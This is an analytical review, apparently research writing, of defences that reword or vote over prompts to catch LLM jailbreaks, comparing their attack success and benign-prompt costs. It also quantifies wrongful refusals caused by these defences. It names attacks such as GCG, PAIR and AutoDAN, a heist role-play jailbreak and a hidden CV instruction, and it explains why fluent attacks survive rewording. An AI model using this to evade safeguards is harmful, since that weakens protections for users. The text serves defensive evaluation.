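Zhang and colleagues confirm that benign prompts that look harmful cause false alarms, because safety training sometimes leads a model to refuse them. They don't report how many of these refusals came from the original wording and how many from the rewording.

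### Does changed meaning explain the extra false alarms?

If Zhang and colleagues are right, edits that disturb the meaning more should cause more false alarms. The results fit this prediction. Punctuation insertion wrongly flagged 8.1% of benign prompts, back-translation 20.7% and synonym replacement 27.5%.

Overwriting part of a prompt raised the false alarm rate by six to eight percentage points in comparisons of two simpler edits, insertion and replacement. The random versions of both select characters at a rate of 0.5% and use the same six-character placeholder, but only replacement overwrites any of the original text. Random replacement wrongly flagged 17.2% of benign prompts and random insertion 11.3%. For the targeted versions, the rates were 19.5% and 11.6%. A synonym for the wrong sense of a word probably does similar harm, although this comparison doesn't test that directly.

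Stray punctuation seldom changes a prompt's meaning, so the false alarm rate for punctuation insertion, about 8%, is a rough estimate of the rate without rewording. If unaltered copies produced the same rate, this would account for around 30% of synonym replacement's false alarms and 39% of back-translation's. The true shares may be smaller, because a misplaced question mark can still cause a model to misinterpret a prompt.

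The remaining false alarms may not all come from changed meaning. Models tend to repeat the user's words, so if "broken" heating becomes "faulty" heating in a request for a letter, the same word may change in the letter. JailGuard compares the words in the answers, so even a faithful synonym can raise the divergence. A larger edit may also be more likely to change the model's answer when two answers are about equally likely. Both effects would produce much the same ranking as changed meaning.

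Zhang and colleagues tested between 2 and 32 variants on 1,000 prompts. With synonym replacement and back-translation, accuracy tended to fall as the number of variants rose, which they attribute to how heavily these methods modify a prompt. But more variants mean more chances of an odd answer, whatever the cause, so the trend doesn't establish that heavy modification is responsible.

Their error analysis of the default mixture raises a further question. They divide its mistakes into two groups:

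- prompts that JailGuard would have classified correctly if it had used only one of the mixture's three kinds of edit
- prompts that it got wrong with every one of the three

The Telegram request belongs to the second group. Choosing the best edit for each prompt would have given 95.89% accuracy, so 411 of the 10,000 prompts fall in that group. The mixture raised about 830 false alarms. Even if all 411 prompts were benign, at least half of the false alarms must have come from prompts that at least one kind of edit, used alone, classified correctly.

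This may be consistent with the statement that open-ended requests were the main cause, even though the two seem to conflict. An open-ended request can pass on one run and fail on the next by chance, and choosing the best of three results afterwards gives it three chances to pass. Repeated runs are needed to tell a badly chosen edit from bad luck.

Refusals may have caused more of the false alarms than the Telegram example suggests. When Zhang and colleagues applied a vote on refusal phrases to the mixture's answers, the vote flagged 4.8% of benign prompts, or about 290. JailGuard's own test would normally flag these too, so refusals may have caused about a third of its 830 false alarms. This estimate is rough because an ordinary answer can contain "I'm sorry", and GPT-3.5 may also have refused some of the original prompts.

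Zhang and colleagues suggest adding an AI filter to recognise open-ended and harmful-looking benign prompts. But attackers often disguise jailbreaks as requests for fiction, and in one that got past JailGuard, the attacker posed as a story writer. A filter that exempted creative requests would need to distinguish genuine ones from disguised attacks, which is the problem the detector was supposed to solve.

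### A control experiment

Researchers could separate the causes by giving the model three sets of inputs for each benign prompt and comparing the false positive rates:

| Set | What the model receives | Possible causes of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | The original prompt eight times | Many good answers, an unsure model, or an original that looks harmful |
| Checked variants | Eight rewordings that passed a fidelity check | The same causes, plus any effect of new wording with the same meaning |
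| Unchecked variants | Eight rewordings straight from the program | All of these, plus changed meaning |

If the three rates were 8%, 12% and 27%, changed meaning would account for about 15 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues would then be largely right, and a better source of synonyms would prevent most of the extra false alarms. If the rates were 8%, 25% and 27%, most of the extra false alarms would come from faithful rewording, and better synonyms would hardly help.

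The model, its settings and the threshold have to stay the same throughout. If the program can't produce eight faithful variants of a prompt, the researchers should remove that prompt from all three sets, or the checked set will contain easier prompts than the others. They should also compare variants with similar numbers of changed words, because lightly edited variants are more likely to pass the check. They should run each set several times, since a single verdict depends partly on chance.

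Two additions would separate the remaining causes of false alarms. A judge could mark which answers are refusals, which would show how often rewording makes a harmless request look harmful. Questions with known answers would show whether the answers to the eight copies state different facts, which means the model is unsure, or only phrase the same fact differently.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) already uses parts of this design. It measures the effects of chance and wording separately, using ten repeated runs of one prompt and 30 different wordings.

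In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts about dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first, and two judges accepted 262 of the new versions as faithful. The accepted rewordings caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models. This suggests that faithful rewording can be fairly harmless, although individual answers can change in both directions without changing the overall rate.

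The judges rejected 8% of the rewordings. If a defence's rewordings failed independently at that rate, about half of all sets of eight would include at least one unfaithful rewording. JailGuard can flag a prompt because of a single odd answer, so even a good rewriting model could cause many false alarms.

### How much do answers vary without rewording?

Recent models can give different answers to identical prompts even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes a test in which researchers sent each prompt ten times at this setting. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5%. Some services don't allow the setting. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026) reports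 that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects it when used through Amazon Bedrock.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares exact repeats with altered inputs, which is the closest test to the proposed control. At temperature 0, the share of distinct outputs rose from 24% with exact repeats to 57% with altered inputs for GPT-4o mini, and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer even when the prompt stayed the same, so researchers who tested only reworded prompts could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the rewording.

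Differently worded answers won't necessarily cross JailGuard's threshold. Jiang, Chai and colleagues had 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the answers a model gave to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river or a weaver. Many open-ended requests may therefore not be flagged. But JailGuard acts on the most divergent pair of answers, so it could still flag a prompt whose answers are similar on average. Jiang, Chai and colleagues also used different embeddings, so their scores aren't directly comparable with JailGuard's.

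Random variation can change the content of an answer as well as its wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), models acting as judges repeated the same evaluations. GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts had a flip rate of 13.9% at temperature 1 and 7.9% at temperature 0. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 13.3% and 2.8%.

### How much does faithful rewording add?

Language models change many of their answers when a question is paraphrased, even when the paraphrase has been checked for meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and maths questions. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write the paraphrases and discarded any that shared too many words with the original. They also discarded any that a language model judged to differ in meaning, or that failed a test of whether each version entailed the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs of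 originals and paraphrases agreed that 92% to 98% of the pairs, depending on the dataset, asked exactly the same thing.

The next table shows the share of questions on which a model's answers to the different wordings didn't all get the same mark. Answers to factual questions were marked correct, incorrect or not attempted, and answers to maths questions were marked correct or incorrect.

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 32B |
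|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 31% | 21% | 26% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 32% | 15% | 16% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 28% | 8% | 12% |

Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, because answers that became wrong partly cancelled out answers that became right. This doesn't help a detector, which classifies each prompt separately.

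Faghih and colleagues attribute the changes to wording because they set the models to answer deterministically. Some of the variation in the OpenAI models may still be random, because GPT-4.1 mini often changed its verdicts at temperature 0. A few paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. Even so, the results make it likely that rewording can cause false alarms without changing the meaning.

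GPT-3.5, the model used in JailGuard's main test, was less stable than GPT-4.1 on all four datasets. JailGuard might therefore raise fewer false alarms with a more stable model. Among the Qwen3 models, larger sizes and reasoning mode also made answers more consistent, but some inconsistency remained.

Results for two stronger models from 2025 differed sharply. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the largest loss of accuracy from each group of edits:

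| Model | Paraphrases | Word-level edits, such as typos and split words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 points | 9.3 points |

GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and some changed only the vocabulary, as synonym replacement does when a chat model chooses the words. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewording may make a question easier by standardising its language. They ran each test only once, so the losses include some random variation. The figures are also averages, so individual answers may have changed in opposite directions without showing in them.

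Multiple-choice tests probably understate the problem for a detector like JailGuard. A model can explain its answer in many ways and still choose the same option, but JailGuard compares the whole explanation.

### Which benign prompts suffer most?

Rewording is most likely to change the meaning of prompts that ask about their own wording. If a user pastes in a letter and asks for corrections, synonym replacement produces eight different letters, and the model corrects each one. The answers then differ even if the model makes no mistakes. Requests to translate a quotation have the same problem.

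Rewording is especially likely to break code because many programming terms are also English words. WordNet lists "publish" as a synonym for "print" and "sum" as a synonym for "total", so simple synonym replacement could turn `print(total)` into `publish(sum)`. One answer might then explain the user's real bug, while another explains that `publish` doesn't exist. Back-translation can also change punctuation and indentation, which both matter in Python.

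Synonym replacement can corrupt names that are also ordinary words. A program that doesn't recognise names could change a question about the singer Kate Bush into one about "Kate Shrub". The model may still answer about Kate Bush, but it may also invent an answer or reply that it has no information about such a singer. If the expected answer is only a date or a title, either of those last two replies would differ from it almost entirely.

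Changing a number or unit can greatly alter a prompt's meaning without causing a false alarm. WordNet groups "second" with "minute" because both can mean a short moment, so synonym replacement could turn "How far does light travel in a second?" into "How far does light travel in a minute?" The correct answer would be 60 times larger, but the two answers might share most of their words, and JailGuard could find them similar enough to let the prompt through. The user would then be unaffected, because JailGuard has the model answer the original prompt.

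Format rules are more likely to cause a false alarm because one short rule can control the whole answer. If a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no only" and a variant loses the word "only", the model may answer the original in one word and the variant in several paragraphs. Similarly, a reworded request for JSON, a structured format that programs read, could produce ordinary prose.

Repetitive benign prompts are a problem specific to JailGuard's default mixture. Its targeted insertion method selects the three sentences whose words recur most often and edits them at five times the normal rate. Zhang and colleagues chose this method because jailbreak templates are repetitive, and they consider such repetition rare in benign prompts. A tenancy agreement that keeps referring to "the tenant" and "the landlord" is also repetitive, so if a user asks for a summary of one, the heaviest edits may fall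 on its main clauses.

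## What happens when the model answers the reworded prompt instead?

When a model answers the reworded prompt, ordinary users get worse answers instead of false alarms. On models from 2023, rewording stopped most gibberish attacks and roughly half to three quarters of fluent ones, but it also made the models worse at arithmetic and at following exact instructions. Some designs avoid part of this loss by using the reworded prompt only to decide whether to refuse, and otherwise answering the original prompt.

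### Rewriting the prompt once

The simplest design rewrites the prompt once and sends the result to the model. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase prompts for three small open models. The attack prompts were harmful requests with a 20-token GCG suffix. The last column below shows how often each model complied with the same requests without the suffix.

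| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed almost all of the adversarial suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. But it can't make a model refuse a request it would answer without the suffix, and Alpaca answered nearly all harmful requests that way. Alpaca's small improvement came from GPT-3.5, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, so Alpaca received an apology instead of the request.

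Rewording harmless prompts made the models' answers worse on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older model. Scores fell by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. One cause was that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. The researchers also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, which would have cut detail from longer prompts.

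Jain and colleagues suggest paraphrasing only prompts that another detector has flagged. After a false alarm, the user would then get a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal.

### Translating through several languages

Back-translation can do the rewriting too. Yung and colleagues used Google Translate on PAIR's fluent jailbreaks and averaged the results over ten sets of translations. On Vicuna, the attack success rate fell as they added languages:

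| Languages between the two English versions | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| One, chosen at random | 52% |
| Three, chosen at random | about 31% |
| Three from outside the Indo-European family | 26% |

Translating prompts through five random languages worked no better than translating them through three non-Indo-European ones, so the researchers used those three in their other tests. In those tests, the method stopped about 70% of PAIR attacks on average across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, and over 70% of GCG attacks on Vicuna.

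The researchers also had GPT-4 reword prompts in three ways: swapping words for synonyms, changing the forms of words and paraphrasing the whole prompt. Each method stopped 10% to 30% fewer attacks than the three translations. GPT-4 sometimes returned the prompt unchanged, so the researchers checked its rewordings by hand. An automatic defence would lack this check and let unchanged attacks through.

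Yung and colleagues say translation helps because it tends to replace rare terms with common ones, which can turn a roundabout description of a crime into a plain request that the model refuses. Each translation system has to find an equivalent in the next language, and a general term is more likely to have one.

The researchers tested part of this explanation on 50 PAIR prompts for each of the four models. After translation, the prompts were 6% to 7% shorter and had almost 20% fewer words from outside the Oxford 3000, a list of common English words for learners. The plainer vocabulary may not be why the attacks failed, because three translations can also garble a role-play until the model answers a different, harmless question. Such an answer also counts as a successful defence when the attack success rate is calculated. Counting refusals separately would help to distinguish the two explanations,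 since a model should refuse a plainly harmful request but often wouldn't refuse a garbled one.

The arithmetic test suggests that garbling was fairly common. Three translations cut GPT-4's score on the 500 school maths problems from 435 to 357. Wrong answers more than doubled, from 65 to 143, and GPT-4 failed at least 78 (18%) of the problems it had solved in their original wording. Yung and colleagues are too generous in calling this a "promising low impact" on the grounds that GPT-4 kept more than 80% of its original performance.

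This difference is too large to be due to chance. When Faghih and colleagues tested other models with paraphrases checked for meaning, average accuracy usually changed by at most about a third as much. Translations that changed the problem therefore probably caused most of the lost answers.

If a service received 1,000 prompts a day, 20 of them attacks and the other 980 maths problems like these, the defence would stop about 14 attacks and cause about 153 extra wrong answers. The researchers chose arithmetic because it is a severe test. Rewording would probably do less harm to a request for a letter, and they acknowledge that other kinds of prompt need testing. They also measured the loss of accuracy only for three languages, so their results don't show how much smaller it would be with one.

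MathAttack alters words in maths problems to make a model answer wrongly. The same translation defence stopped almost 40% of 300 such attacks on GPT-4. A maths service would have to weigh that gain against the ordinary problems that translation spoils.

### Voting on whether to refuse

A single rewording can leave an attack intact by chance, so some defences reword the prompt several times and take a majority vote on the answers. SmoothLLM introduced this approach for jailbreaks. It alters a set percentage of the characters in each of *N* copies of the prompt. A judge, which can be a list of refusal phrases or another model, marks each answer as jailbroken or safe, and the user receives a randomly chosen answer from the majority.

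Suppose that each copy independently has probability *α* of producing a safe answer. Robey and colleagues show that the probability of the whole defence working is

P(safe) = Σ C(*N*, *t*) × *α*ᵗ × (1 − *α*)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where *t* is the number of safe answers and runs from *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*, and C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. A tie counts as safe. With ten copies, the formula gives:

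| Chance that one copy is safe | Chance that the vote is safe |
|---|---|
| 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 90% | over 99.9% |

Voting therefore strengthens a rewording that usually breaks the attack and weakens one that usually doesn't.

It also prevents many wrongful refusals. If rewording a benign prompt causes a refusal 10% of the time, the chance of five or more refusals in ten copies is about 0.2%. Under JailGuard's rule, where one refusal among eight answers is usually enough, the same prompt would raise a false alarm 57% of the time.

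The vote gives no such protection against wrong answers, because it only determines whether the model refuses. If three of the ten copies have lost an important detail, the model may still answer all ten. The user then has a 30% chance of getting an answer to a damaged prompt.

Robey and colleagues tested ten copies with 5% of the characters altered. GCG's success fell to 1% or less on all four models, but PAIR's fluent prompts were harder to stop:

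| Model | PAIR success, no defence | With SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% |

They used multiple-choice questions to measure how much accuracy the model loses on harmless prompts. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% with 20 copies and the gentlest kind of edit. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%, and Vicuna lost a fifth of its advantage over guessing. With two copies it scored only 60.2%. One reason may be that a tied vote leads to a refusal, so with two copies a single refusal is enough.

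At this strength, Vicuna's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 33.1% to at most 25.8%, about what guessing would score with four options. This doesn't match the researchers' description of the OpenBookQA results as particularly close to those of the undefended models.

### Voting on synonyms and translations

SemanticSmooth, a system by Ji and colleagues, keeps the vote but replaces the character edits with seven kinds of rewording: correcting spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, replacing nouns and verbs with synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing, and laying the prompt out under headings. The protected model itself rewords the prompt, following a written instruction for each kind.

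The table gives Ji and colleagues' results for Vicuna-13B with ten copies per prompt. The attacks covered 50 harmful requests, so each one counts for two percentage points. InstructionFollow contains 541 prompts with rules that a program can check, such as a required closing phrase. The AlpacaEval figure is the share of answers that GPT-4 rated above those of an older OpenAI model.

| Rewording | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | InstructionFollow | AlpacaEval |
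|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% | 86.9% |
| Random character swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% | 58.7% |
| Spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 50% | 42.9% | 81.9% |
| Synonyms | 10% | 48% | 44% | 37.8% | 74.5% |
| Translation | 8% | 46% | 48% | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% | 63.1% |
| Random mixture of all seven | 8% | 44% | 44% | 30.7% | 68.2% |
| Learned choice | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% | 84.4% |

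Synonyms and translation stopped almost the same number of attacks, but translation harmed benign answers more. The translation results are weak evidence about back-translation because the system leaves the prompt in French. Vicuna's lower scores may partly reflect how well it understood French.

The results for spelling correction cast doubt on how much the synonyms achieved. PAIR prompts rarely contain spelling mistakes, and in one example the "corrected" prompt was identical to the original. Yet spelling correction cut PAIR's success from 100% to 52%, compared with 48% for synonyms. All the attacks had worked on undefended Vicuna, but some may have worked only by luck and failed when the model answered ten more times. Ji and colleagues don't report a vote over ten unaltered copies, which would show how much of the reduction came from rewording.

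Replacing words with synonyms can make a model fail a benign prompt that requires exact wording. In one example, the user wanted a poem about missed classes that ended with the exact phrase "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" The synonym version changed the phrase to "Can I reclaim the funds expended on the classes I have missed?", and Vicuna ended the poem with that instead. The French version left the phrase in English, and Vicuna ended the poem with the correct wording.

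Synonym replacement lowered InstructionFollow scores more on Llama-2-7B (from 44.7% to 23.1%) than on GPT-3.5 (from 60.8% to 48.7%). Each model rewrote its own prompts, so a model that writes poor synonyms makes both the prompt and the answer worse.

Rewording also showed that GCG's gibberish suffixes had some meaning for the model. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 GCG prompts, 83 became readable requests with a recognisable trick, such as asking for the harmful material as a poem or in a humorous tone. People who were shown Vicuna's answer to an original GCG prompt and two paraphrased prompts picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A paraphrase can preserve the trick in plain English, but GCG still succeeded only 12% of the time after paraphrasing.

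### Learning which rewording to use

Heavy rewording stops more attacks, and light rewording does less harm to benign prompts. Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small program, which they call a policy, to choose the kind of rewording for each prompt. An encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, and one trained layer gives each of the seven kinds a probability. Training maximises

E[refused(attack prompt)] + E[correct(benign prompt)]

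Here E is the average over many prompts. "Refused" is 1 if the model refuses the reworded attack and −1 if it answers. "Correct" is 1 for a right answer to a reworded benign prompt and −1 for a wrong one. To save computation, training uses one rewording at a time and leaves out the vote.

The policy learned to use mostly summaries and headings for attacks, and spelling correction and tense changes for benign prompts. In effect, it became an attack detector that rewrote suspicious prompts heavily and left the rest nearly intact. Synonym replacement and translation were not among the methods it used most.

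Its results on Vicuna were the best overall, with attack success of 2% to 26% and a loss of only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval. The policy was trained on 50 prompts each from GCG, PAIR and InstructionFollow, so AutoDAN and AlpacaEval, which supplied no training examples, are fairer tests. The policy did well on both. On Llama 2, scores on benign prompts fell further, from 44.7% to 31.1% on InstructionFollow and from 90.4% to 81.9% on AlpacaEval.

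### Guessing the prompt from the answer

Prompt inference from the response, the defence that Wang and colleagues call "backtranslation", also has the model answer a second prompt. The full algorithm has four steps:

1. The target model answers the original prompt *S*. If the answer *O* is a refusal, the system returns a standard refusal.
2. A language model reads *O* and guesses the request behind it, *S*′. Its instructions are to give the most harmful request if several would fit.
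3. A filter checks whether *S*′ could plausibly have led to *O*. If not, the user receives *O*.
4. The target model answers *S*′. If it refuses, the system returns the standard refusal. Otherwise the user receives *O*.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a PAIR prompt that casts GPT-3.5 as a criminal mastermind planning a heist. The model wrote a plan, and did so again when the researchers paraphrased the prompt, because the paraphrase kept the role-play. The prompt guessed from the plan was simply "Steal from a high-value target", and GPT-3.5 refused it.

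A bad guess can cause a wrongful refusal, since the guessing model looks for harmful requests. The filter reduces this risk by calculating how likely the target model would be to write *O* in reply to *S*′:

*l* = (1/*N*) × Σ log P(*O*ᵢ | *S*′, *O*₁ … *O*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *O*ᵢ is the *i*th token of the answer, and the sum covers the first *N* tokens. If *l* falls below a threshold, the system ignores the guess because it doesn't match the answer. The researchers set the threshold at −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token. The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, so they used the filter only on open models.

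MT-Bench is a set of 80 benign prompts, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. On Vicuna, the filter raised the average score from 6.11 to 6.34 without letting more PAIR attacks through. A stricter threshold of −1 raised the score to 6.40 but also raised PAIR's success rate from 6% to 10%, because the system lets an answer through whenever it rejects the guess.

The next table converts the researchers' defence success rates into attack success rates. An attack counted as successful only if the judge, GPT-4, gave the answer the maximum harm rating of 10, so some harmful answers may have counted as safe. PAP is an attack that uses persuasive arguments.

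| Attack and model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Prompt inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna-13B | 92% | 8% | 16% | 2% |
| PAIR on Vicuna-13B | 92% | 24% | 20% | 6% |
| AutoDAN on Vicuna-13B | 96% | 76% | 70% | 4% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 64% | 30% | 22% | 12% |
| PAP on GPT-3.5 | 92% | 80% | 62% | 30% |

Prompt inference did best in every row, and by a wide margin against AutoDAN's long templates. Its advantage over rewording is that the guessing model never sees the attacker's text directly. It still depends on the target model refusing plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues add that it may fail when the attacker asks for the answer in a cipher, because the guessing model may not understand the cipher.

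Prompt injections would be a problem too, although the researchers tested only jailbreaks. If a hidden line in a CV makes the model praise the candidate, the inferred prompt might be a request for a favourable assessment. Nothing in that request would make the model refuse, so the user would receive the tampered answer.

### Why an accepted answer stays unchanged

In prompt inference, the target model writes its answer before the system guesses the prompt. The system uses the guessed prompt only as a test and discards the model's reply to it. A poor guess can therefore cause a refusal, but it can't change an answer that the user receives.

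The MT-Bench scores show how much quality each defence lost:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrase | Prompt inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.71 | 7.35 | 8.43 | 8.60 |
| Llama-2-13B | 7.36 | 5.81 | 7.23 | 7.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.80 | 5.89 | 6.69 | 6.34 |

Apart from random variation, all the losses under prompt inference must come from wrongful refusals. If each refusal scores 1, the drop on Vicuna implies that the system refused about 8% of benign prompts. The same calculation for GPT-3.5 gives 1% to 2%. Most users would have noticed no difference, because the loss would have fallen on the few whose prompts were refused.

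Paraphrasing appears to do little harm on this test, and on Vicuna it beat prompt inference. But when Ji and colleagues applied Jain and colleagues' paraphrase defence to Vicuna-13B, the AlpacaEval score fell from 86.9% to 72.2% and the InstructionFollow score from 46.8% to 29.8%. An answer that reads well can get a high overall rating even if it breaks one of the user's rules, but a program that checks the rules will detect the error. A defence that scores well only on overall ratings may therefore still spoil the answers to many requests with exact requirements.

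Prompt inference takes extra time, though less than voting. On MT-Bench prompts, Vicuna took an average of 42 seconds without a defence, 87 seconds with prompt inference and 128 seconds with SmoothLLM's voting. Wang and colleagues cut the 87 seconds to 50 by generating only the first 20 tokens of the second reply, which are usually enough to recognise a refusal. With this change, GCG's success rate rose only from 2% to 4%.

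### Attackers who can test the defended model

Most of the results so far come from attackers who wrote their prompts for an undefended model. An attacker who can query the defended system will discard prompts that fail and keep revising. Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against defended Vicuna:

| Rewording | PAIR success | AutoDAN success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 90% |
| Synonyms | 56% | 78% |
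| Translation into French | 72% | 74% |
| Summary | 38% | 46% |
| Learned choice | 34% | 42% |

Back-translation stopped almost none of the PAIR attacks, and synonym replacement stopped about a quarter. On Llama 2, back-translation raised AutoDAN's success rate from 36% to 40%, a difference of only two prompts.

Wang and colleagues obtained worse results for the older defences. When PAIR could query defended Vicuna, it succeeded 98% of the time against SmoothLLM and 96% against paraphrasing, compared with 92% against no defence. Ji and colleagues reported 48% and 70% for the same two defences. Different attack settings and judges may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues allowed 20 parallel conversations of three rounds each. If each of those 60 attempts had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. PAIR succeeded less often against prompt inference,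 but still did so 44% of the time.

Robey and colleagues found that adapting GCG to SmoothLLM didn't make the attack more effective. GCG needs to calculate how a small change in the prompt affects the output. SmoothLLM's random character edits prevent this, so they attacked an approximation of it that altered tokens instead of characters. Their result applies to gibberish suffixes, so it doesn't conflict with PAIR's success.

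Attackers can also target the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues used Llama 2 as the paraphraser and gave the attacker full access to its internals. The attacker found an input that made Llama 2 return exactly a chosen string of ten gibberish tokens. Jain and colleagues expect this to be much harder when the attacker can't see inside the paraphraser.

### Voting first, then answering the original

A voting defence can also answer the original prompt once the vote accepts it. Robey and colleagues tried this with a stricter vote, in which a single safe answer among the ten outweighs nine jailbroken ones. PAIR succeeded on Vicuna 43% of the time, compared with 47% against ordinary SmoothLLM, and scores on InstructionFollow matched those of the undefended model.

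The written rule seems to contain a mistake. Under it, the system answers the original prompt when the vote finds the prompt safe because some copies failed to jailbreak the model. In a real attack, the system would then return the harmful answer. The results make sense if the system does the reverse, refusing when any copy produces a refusal and answering the original only when none does.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) builds on both voting systems. The method damages random characters or words in each copy, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewordings. The damage is meant to break the attack, and the repair gives the model readable text. If most of the answers aren't refusals, the user receives the answer to the original prompt. The researchers report that this stopped more attacks and preserved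 benign answers better than earlier defences.

The guarantee in the title has a condition. To succeed with probability at least 1 − *ε*, a vote over *N* copies needs each copy to produce a refusal with probability

*α* ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/*ε*) / 2*N*)

With ten copies and a target of 95%, the bound requires each copy to produce a refusal about 89% of the time. The exact formula for ten copies shows that 70% is enough, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight. More importantly, nobody knows the refusal rate *α* for a new attack in advance, so neither formula can guarantee that the defence will stop it.

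These defences add little protection to models that already resist most attacks. *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models with a range of attacks and defences, including SmoothLLM. The defences typically cut attack success by a third to a half, but attacks on Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o already succeeded less than 3% of the time without any defence. On those models, such a defence would stop one or two more attacks in every hundred, while any loss of quality from rewording would still affect benign prompts. Newer models weren't always safer. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B succeeded more than 20% of the time without a defence, and defences helped most on vulnerable models like these.

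## When does rewording fail to disrupt an attack?

Rewording tends to fail when an attack depends on its meaning, because a faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning. In a 2026 audit of six open models, a vote over seven reworded copies did not reduce the success of fluent jailbreaks. Rewording can still disrupt some of these attacks, since a model may refuse one wording of a request and answer another.

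### Why fidelity also protects attacks

A GCG suffix works only as a nearly exact string, so a rewording that preserves the prompt's meaning will usually destroy the suffix. But if a CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, a good translation into French and back preserves that instruction, and a model that followed the original will probably follow the reworded version.

Pratap and colleagues call the second kind of attack semantic, meaning that it reads as ordinary fluent text and has no short part whose removal would make it harmless.

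Bad rewording can still break such an attack by accident. Let *f* be the share of variants that keep the prompt's meaning. Let *b*₁ be the chance that a faithful variant stops the attack, and *b*₂ the chance that an unfaithful one does. Then

P(a variant stops the attack) = *f* × *b*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *b*₂

Suppose a variant has a 5% chance of stopping the attack if it keeps the prompt's meaning (*b*₁) and a 60% chance if it doesn't (*b*₂). With a crude synonym program that keeps the meaning 60% of the time, each variant has a 27% chance of stopping the attack. With a better program that keeps the meaning 95% of the time, the chance is 8%. If an attack is detected when at least one of eight variants stops it, the better program lowers the chance of detection from 92% to 48%. Ordinary users would be much better off, because an average of 0.4 of the eight variants would change the meaning of their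 prompts, instead of 3.2.

Higher fidelity therefore helps both benign users and this kind of attacker. This conflict does not arise for gibberish suffixes, where *b*₁ is already close to 100%.

### The same defence against both kinds of attack

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tested SmoothLLM on attacks of both kinds. SmoothLLM alters characters, not words, but it relies on the same fragility. The researchers used ten copies with 10% of the characters changed. They also tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable and passes everything else on unchanged. The table shows attack success on 100 harmful requests:

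| Attack and model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna | 80% | 3% | 4% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 69% | 69% | 55% |
| Machiavelli role-play on Vicuna | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 71% | 17% | 5% |

On Vicuna, SmoothLLM stopped nearly all the gibberish attacks that had worked, but only about a fifth of the fluent ones.

The GPT-3.5 row seems to contradict this, since PAIR's success fell from 71% to 5% with SmoothLLM. But it also fell to 17% with the filter, which the researchers found effective only against GCG. If the filter let PAIR's fluent prompts through unchanged, most of the prompts that had worked must have failed because GPT-3.5 answered differently when the researchers sent them again. Without the filter result, the whole fall would have appeared to be due to SmoothLLM.

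### Where the argument is too strong

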